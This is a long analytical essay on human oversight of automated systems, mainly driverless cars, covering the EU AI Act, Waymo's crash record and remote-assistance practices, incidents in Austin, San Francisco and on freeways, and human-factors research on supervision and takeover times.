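Even if the machine became more accurate than any human assistant, many people would still want a person to make certain decisions, because a person can explain a choice and a court can hold them responsible for it. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that someone who remotely helps a stuck robotaxi should have defined powers, and that regulators should know which actions the helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw the authority.

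Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person helps much less if a blurred photograph misleads them both, as the tables above show.

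Under the original Act, most of these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. A postponement proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 moves the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

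Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, objects that duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on either.

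Article 14 requires effective oversight and warns of automation bias, as its defenders can point out. But people who know about a bias can still have it, and a developer could satisfy much of the article with a stop button and a training course. Green's demand for evidence seems right for vehicles too. A company that relies on remote assistants should be able to show how often they correct the car and how often they give it wrong guidance.

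In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human overseer to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. After an accident, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control, and the technology's reputation is preserved. One of her cases is Air France 447. Cummings writes of pilot error, while Elish emphasizes the automation that had left the pilots out of practice and then returned control to them at the worst moment. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different remedies.

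The best reply to Elish is to hold whoever controls the system responsible for what it does. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while an approved car drives itself, and makes a company answerable for how the car drives. This also weakens the original argument, because if a company can answer for a decision, accountability doesn't require a person to make it at the time.

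### The crash record

The main objection to keeping people in the loop is that people fail too. They drive drunk, tired and distracted, and they handle some emergencies badly. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel and crash far less often than human drivers do:

| Who did the analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Serious | 95% fewer |
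| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, July 2026 | About 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% fewer |

The figure for serious crashes comes from Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's count of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Together, the count and the percentage imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports an even larger difference for pedestrians and cyclists. The Insurance Institute's independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's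 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These differences are large, and the independent study makes it hard to dismiss them as the result of Waymo choosing flattering numbers. But Waymo compares its cars with average drivers on surface streets, and that average includes drunk drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver. The overall figure can also hide worse results in one city. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception, and Austin accounted for only about 16 million of the 221 million miles that Waymo had counted by the end of March.

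Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as a self-driving car blocking an ambulance. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) point out that a human driver is a safeguard as well as a risk, and would notice a passenger who had passed out or teenagers hanging out of the windows. Yarin and Anand, who used to work on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, accept that self-driving cars have made the roads safer and that many passengers, especially women, feel safer without a stranger driving.

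Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that a car doesn't need someone in the driver's seat watching the road. The most important limit of this evidence is that Waymo's cars already have people in the loop. Cummings told Physics Today that every self-driving car in use today has remote operators looking after it, so the record can't show how the same cars would do without operators to call.

### Why a better average leaves the tail open

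A fleet can have an excellent average and still be worse than people in rare emergencies. Suppose one kind of emergency occurs once per 10 million miles, and the car always has an injury crash when it happens, while a human driver would have one only a tenth of the time. Over 271 million miles, the cars would have about 27 of these crashes and human drivers about three. Those 27 could easily be among Waymo's 185. The cars would then be ten times as dangerous as people in these emergencies, and the overall reduction would still be 82%.

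If remote assistants could prevent half of the 27 crashes, they would cut the fleet's remaining injury crashes by about 7%. The case for employing them depends on whether that benefit outweighs their cost and the mistakes they would introduce, not on how the fleet compares with human drivers. To estimate the benefit, a company could simulate the software deciding alone in situations where its cars have asked for help, and compare the outcomes with what the assistants advised.

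The average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but the cars in a fleet run the same software. An unfamiliar condition can therefore affect hundreds of them on the same evening, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025. A hundred cars blocking junctions at once during an emergency can do more harm than a hundred blocking them on different days, even though the failure rate per mile is the same.

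None of this is a reason to keep driverless cars off the road. Someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive home tired can reasonably go by the average, and 841 fewer injury crashes means a great deal less harm. But a regulator must also consider the exceptions. The US road safety regulator said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky proposes that these standards require manufacturers to identify the situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or other people's safety, and to demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops.

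## Remote assistance for driverless cars and the incidents that tested it

Every company that runs driverless vehicles on American roads employs people to assist the vehicles remotely. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, sent seven of these companies 14 questions about this work, and their replies contain much of what the public knows about it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The replies describe how remote assistance is meant to work, but three incidents between December 2025 and November 2026 are better evidence of how well it works in practice.

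### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where an unusual pattern of cones could be closing either of two lanes. *Fleet response* (2024), a Waymo blog post, uses a similar example. The car sends a question, and software passes it to an available agent who is certified to answer questions of that kind. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the agents wait in a shared pool until a request arrives, and don't watch particular cars or look out for trouble. A car may send a request as a precaution even when it could confidently continue without help.

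The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The answer can take several forms:

- a fact, such as which lane the cones close, or a plain yes or no
- a request to use a particular lane
- a proposed path, for instance over a private driveway, which the cars normally avoid, to let a lorry through on a narrow street

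Some requests are simpler still, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean.

The car keeps sensing its surroundings and planning its next move while it waits for an agent's answer. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. If an answer does arrive, the car checks it against the current scene. In one video that Waymo cites, a car delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car can also reject a suggestion or stay where it is, in which case a roadside crew may have to retrieve it. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent is then available to help other cars.

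### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent. Half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 include a specialist team, based entirely in the United States, that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 are free for routine questions. The fleet has since grown by about half, so the ratio may have changed.

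The median one-way delay between car and agent was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. This covers only the signal's travel time, not the time to find a free agent, look at the scene and reply. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 seconds to an American centre and 0.5 seconds to the Philippines, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 4 and 7 metres respectively. The difference would matter if a person had to brake for the car, but it matters much less when an agent's answer takes several seconds anyway, especially if the car has already stopped.

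### What seven companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compared the replies in March 2026. These are the main differences:

| Company | Where the assistants work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
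| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for emergencies | 150 ms, or 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

The companies are at different stages. Motional's cars, for example, typically still have a person on board to supervise. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a delay limit for remote assistance.

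All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret but said that interventions per mile have fallen steeply. Motional wrote in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This suggests that the software has become much better at going round obstacles, but not that the cars need less help overall, because a share can also fall when other kinds of request increase.

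Waymo argues, with some justification, that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well a car drives. A car that asks for confirmation of what it was already going to do would look worse than one that never asks and is sometimes wrong. But Markey had also asked how often an answer changes the car's plan, which is closer to a measure of dependence, and Waymo withheld that figure too. Outsiders can work out only a rough upper limit on the rate of requests. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause can give 140 a minute. In February the fleet drove about 400 miles a minute, so the agents can't have been answering more than about one request every three miles, and the real rate could easily be a hundred times lower.

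The companies also did not publish how often their assistants are wrong. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and on how quickly they handle requests, withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and retrains all agents every six months. In 2025 it also had the testing organisation TÜV SÜD audit the programme. The audit confirmed that Waymo follows the industry's recommended practice, but agents can still give some wrong answers under that practice.

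### When advice can't move the car

Tesla is the exception in the table. Its operators can nudge a car a short distance, change its destination or restart its systems. If everything else fails, they can take over a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

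Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the kind of situation Tesla has in mind. On 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped sideways across a street partway through a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists, climbed in, and needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive to a car park. The episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance took another route. Police said there were no serious consequences. Waymo's only comparable tool, which nobody had used outside training by February, lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move slowly off a fast road onto the shoulder.

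Remote driving might have cleared the street sooner, but it is risky because the driver depends on the video and the connection, and anyone who breaks into the system could also steer. Aurora says it designed its lorries to accept no remote steering or braking, which would prevent both attackers and its own staff from driving them remotely.

### Advisers or drivers

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer confirmed that some of its agents work in the Philippines. The company says that they give "advice, not control", and that the car remains responsible for every manoeuvre.

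In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that Waymo's remote agents are remote drivers "in a very real sense". He points out that being in charge of driving is not the same as doing all of it. If an agent tells the car what colour a traffic light is, the agent has done part of the driving, and Koopman says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap. Waymo had described the agent's reply as just one additional input. Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal has for decades been one input among many to a car's computer, and the person pressing it is still a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car asking for help may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds and then return to Level 4.

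That last suggestion fits poorly with SAE International's levels. A Level 2 driver supervises constantly, while a Waymo agent can't brake the car and isn't expected to spot a child stepping off the kerb. SAE's terms also class telling a car the colour of a light as assistance. But Koopman's main argument doesn't depend on the levels. If a car goes when told "green" and waits when told "red", the person who supplies the colour has in effect decided whether it goes, regardless of who steers.

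If the agents count as drivers, someone has to decide what licence they need and which country's law covers their mistakes. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and the company says it trains them in American road rules. Markey's office considers that inadequate.

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, criticises the "gotcha" satisfaction some people took in the testimony, and wants the partnership between people and automated vehicles to become a normal topic of conversation. Koopman's tone is sharper, but his position is similar. He expects remote helpers to remain, and says the real question is whether the car and the helper together are safe enough.

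### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented test of that combination involved one wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan,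 replied "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The car's first decision was right, but the person's answer caused the car to reverse it. We don't know what the car would have done without remote assistance. It might have waited for the bus, or it might have classified the signals as off on its own.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, and his office argues that the incident casts doubt on this. A car can check a path proposed by an agent against what its own sensors detect, as in the video with the cyclist, but it has much less to check an answer against when it requests a fact that its own system can't determine with confidence. Even so, a "No" should have required a second opinion, because a wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong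 "Yes" would have caused only a short wait.

The question also had two parts, so an agent could reply "No" either because the vehicle didn't look like a school bus or because its signals seemed to be off. The car could not have distinguished between these reasons. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

Markey's office raised two possible causes, an agent without an American licence and a slow connection. Neither looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, so probably had an American licence. The signals were on when the car stopped and the stop arms were still out when it drove off, so even video that lagged by several seconds should have shown them.

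Waymo's cars had passed school buses earlier because of a software error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the error to a release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025. Cars stopped for a bus, but the software then wrongly classified them as blocking it and drove them on to clear the road. Police issued 12 citations. Waymo replaced the software in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the agent in Michigan answered "No". The replacement did not remove the risk, because the decision to pass a bus could also depend on a human agent's answer.

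### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and police had to direct traffic at many junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could ask remote agents for confirmation at dark signals, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller and which had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. The company eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

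More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of them. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, so people who needed a car moved had trouble reaching help. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond.

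Both sets of figures can be accurate, but they don't give a failure rate, because Waymo counted crossings and the city counted cars, and one car can cross many junctions. The cars could mostly work out how to proceed at a dark signal, but many stood still because they were waiting for a remote worker to confirm the decision.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they send fewer requests to remote agents. It also told the hearing that it now ranks problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it has per car, or when it would have more capacity.

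### Why the shared pool ran out

The arithmetic of a shared pool explains why 70 agents can be plenty on one day and far too few on another. Waymo hasn't published the numbers needed to reconstruct the blackout, so the following are assumptions:

- On an ordinary day, each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, at a moment that has nothing to do with the other cars.
- An answer takes an agent 30 seconds.
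- In a blackout, 800 cars in one city each ask every two minutes.
- All 70 agents are free to answer.

On the ordinary day the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, which keep 25 agents busy on average. Chance makes that number go up and down, but not by much, because a few cars that ask early are offset by others that ask late. When requests are independent, the standard deviation of the number of busy agents is about the square root of the average:

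√25 = 5

With 40 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, fewer than one request in 200 would have to wait. A company with only 30 cars would need three agents to do as well, even though requests would fill only a quarter of one agent's time on average. The large fleet therefore needs one agent for every 75 cars, while the small one needs one for every ten. A company can save a lot of money by sharing its agents across cities for this reason.

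In the blackout, the 800 cars alone send 400 requests a minute, about 30 times their usual rate, and the agents can answer only 140. The requests no longer spread out over time, because the same event prompts all of them. Sharing agents across cities still helps a little, since a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix, but the 70 agents already include those who serve Phoenix.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose each car can drive for two minutes after an answer before needing another. Then 140 answers a minute keep 280 cars moving. The other 520 are stopped in the street, each waiting nearly four minutes for an answer. To answer all 400 requests a minute, the company would need 200 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

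The result depends heavily on how long each answer takes. At 10 seconds each, 70 agents could give 420 answers a minute and would just about keep up. The "matter of seconds" that Waymo cites may be closer to 10 than to 30 for a simple confirmation. But agents also had to deal with stalled cars and emergency services, and the backlog that day shows that their capacity was too small.

A rule for when a car should ask for help will therefore fail in a crisis if it assumes that every request takes the same time to answer. A confirmation that takes a few seconds on a quiet evening takes several minutes when hundreds of other cars are in the queue, and the waiting car blocks a junction. As a precaution, Zoox puts fewer robotaxis into service when its assistants are busy, according to its letter. That works if demand builds up slowly, but not when the power fails, because the cars are already on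 the road.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

In San Francisco and Austin the cars asked for help. On the freeways in 2026, it is not clear that they did.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. It also made more remote assistance available for any car that still entered a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

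The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police who were making a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan found this confusing the first time, but slowed down and stayed back, as most drivers would. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake, until the police blocked its way.

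Waymo updated its software the same day to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. At the end of the month, Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed lanes, apart from keeping its cars off freeways.

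There is no public information on whether any of these cars requested remote assistance. The spring recall report and the published accounts of the autumn incidents don't mention a request. The stated causes suggest that at least some of the cars didn't make one. According to the spring report, cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A car that doesn't recognise roadworks has no basis for requesting help with them, and if it swerves between cones to avoid something else, its software has already selected a path.

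Speed makes this worse. At 65 mph a car covers about 29 metres a second, so if an agent takes ten seconds to answer, the car travels nearly 300 metres in the meantime. A car can wait at a dark traffic light, but on a freeway it has to slow down first, so it must detect the problem early. The extra remote assistance that Waymo added in June was for cars that had already entered a construction zone, so it couldn't have kept them from entering, though it might have helped get them out.

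The second November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo's cars had stopped for police hand signals but failed to stay stopped. This is more dangerous than failing to move when an officer waves a car through a red light, which usually causes only a delay. Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the recall. The published accounts give no sign that these cars requested remote assistance either.

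### Rules for remote assistants

In March 2026, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Zoox is a partial exception because its purpose-built vehicles operate under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements for it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices. His office also announced planned legislation on where assistants may work, how long the delay may be, what qualifications they need and what companies must report.

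California already has some rules. Zoox says it trains its assistants as the state's DMV regulations require, and Nuro says in its letter that the DMV reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. A state law, AB 1777, sets out how driverless car companies must communicate with emergency services and keep their cars out of areas that responders have closed off. After the blackout, San Francisco officials told Waymo that they expected it to comply. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that before Waymo can return to the freeways, it must prove that its vehicles can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

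Limits on delay and agent location would have done little in any of the three incidents. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was already in the United States, the cars in San Francisco waited for minutes rather than milliseconds, and some of the cars on the freeways may never have sent a request. Reporting requirements look more useful, provided they cover more than annual averages, which would hide the long waits during a blackout. Regulators would learn more from the longest waits on a company's worst day, the number of cars that stood in traffic during them, and the share of answers that later turned out to be wrong.

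## How well people perform as a backup

In Austin, a person's answer sent a stopped car past a school bus, and during the San Francisco blackout people could not answer fast enough. Researchers were describing the causes of such failures long before driverless cars. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied process plants and cockpits, and in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) she observed that designers automated tasks because they thought people were unreliable, but still relied on people for the tasks they didn't know how to automate. Operators ended up with the hardest cases and less preparation for them.

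Operators who only monitor a plant lose practice at controlling it. When experienced operators adjust a plant by hand, they make few moves and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while beginners overshoot and correct. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be a beginner again, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

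The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving, but nobody has time for that in an emergency. Operators can't keep up by watching constantly, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can replace constant watching, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

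Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training. Her paper reports no experiments, so its predictions need other evidence. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies she described remained. How badly they affect a human backup depends on the person's role.

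### Watching a system that is usually right

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it is usually right. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simple flight simulator while software monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the software's failures when it was consistently reliable, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

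Supervisors can miss more failures when they have less to do, which can cancel out much of the benefit of better software. Suppose engineers make failures ten times rarer, but the supervisor then misses 70% of them instead of 10%. The number of uncaught failures falls by only 30%. If a car needs correcting once every 10,000 miles and averages 30 mph, its supervisor will go more than eight 40-hour weeks between corrections.

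### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test driver was behind the wheel. Investigators reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

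| Seconds before impact | Software | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her unknown, plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, holds back braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
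| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it ignored her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was crossing. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Such crossings were not extremely rare. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers said they occasionally met people crossing that way.

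The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than its designers allowed. To guard against false alarms, they had programmed it to wait a second in such cases, and it did not alert the driver during that second. They relied on the driver to see the danger without help.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and once, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had about one second to start responding, while the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four.

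The driver was watching television at the wheel, which is misconduct, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. But it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency and criticised Uber for doing too little about it. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver. She had never been reprimanded and had won a performance award a few months earlier.

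Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was in control, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's standard emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Ordinary drivers with partial automation

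Studies of ordinary drivers suggest that the Tempe driver's inattention was an extreme form of a common problem. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed people who drove a Volvo with lane centring for four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than without it. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, in an earlier part of the research, drivers' chance of seeming disengaged had more than doubled by the end of the month.

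Drivers can learn to respond to attention reminders without watching the road more. In another study that IIHS describes, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and escalated the warning if they didn't respond. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to stop the warnings before they escalated, but they looked away from the road more often around each one. The sample was small, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, in which the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

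Drivers can't get around eye-tracking cameras as easily by nudging the wheel, but these cameras have limits too. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a Ford that hit a stationary car in San Antonio in 2024 at about 75 mph. In the last five seconds, its driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. Each glance reset the timer for the distraction alert, and the system rated him as attentive. The driver ahead of him had swerved to avoid the stationary car.

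In a second Ford crash, in Philadelphia, eye-tracking data showed the driver looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds. She was probably holding a phone in her line of sight, and the camera system could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. According to the NTSB, she failed to respond because of distraction and alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened. Crash investigations don't show how often supervision fails, but these two show that a driver can be facing forward and still not be a working backup.

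### Planted test cases

Another remedy is to give supervisors more to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. To counter this effect, airports insert artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards which ones were planted.

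In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare targets later. The bursts worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, so they also produce more false alarms.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting the computer. Planting test cases in the material a person checks avoids this problem if the system reveals straight away that they were planted. A remote assistance company could easily send its agents recorded scenes with known answers, including school buses with their lights flashing. But nobody can safely stage an emergency on a public road to test the person in the driver's seat.

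### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

A Level 3 car lets the driver do something else until it requests a takeover, so the driver doesn't have to stay vigilant but must then work out what is happening on the road. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) gives the overall mean as 2.72 seconds, with individual averages between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds.

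Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so real drivers, who might not have taken over for months, may be slower than the study averages. Almost all the studies also used simulators.

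Designing for the average takeover time would be a mistake, even if the average were accurate, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal curve, a common model for such data, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of about 1.45, one driver in 60 would take longer than seven seconds and one in 460 longer than ten. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment without time pressure in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages can't be used to predict how often those cases occur.

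A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may still not understand what is happening. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite an experiment in which drivers looked up after 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. In their own study, they showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked each car's speed relative to their own.

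Participants' placement of the cars stopped improving once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. At the speed in the clips, a car travels 42 metres in 1.5 seconds and 196 to 336 metres in 7 to 12 seconds. A driver may be able to brake safely without knowing where every car is, so these times are not a strict minimum. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report for the British government, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies for regaining awareness.

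In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, between 18% and 26% of participants took control before their eyes had returned to the road, so for a moment neither the driver nor the car was monitoring it. When the car prompted participants to monitor the road before asking them to take over, fewer than 2.6% took control without looking first. Early warnings are therefore promising, but they only work if the car detects the problem early enough. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane.

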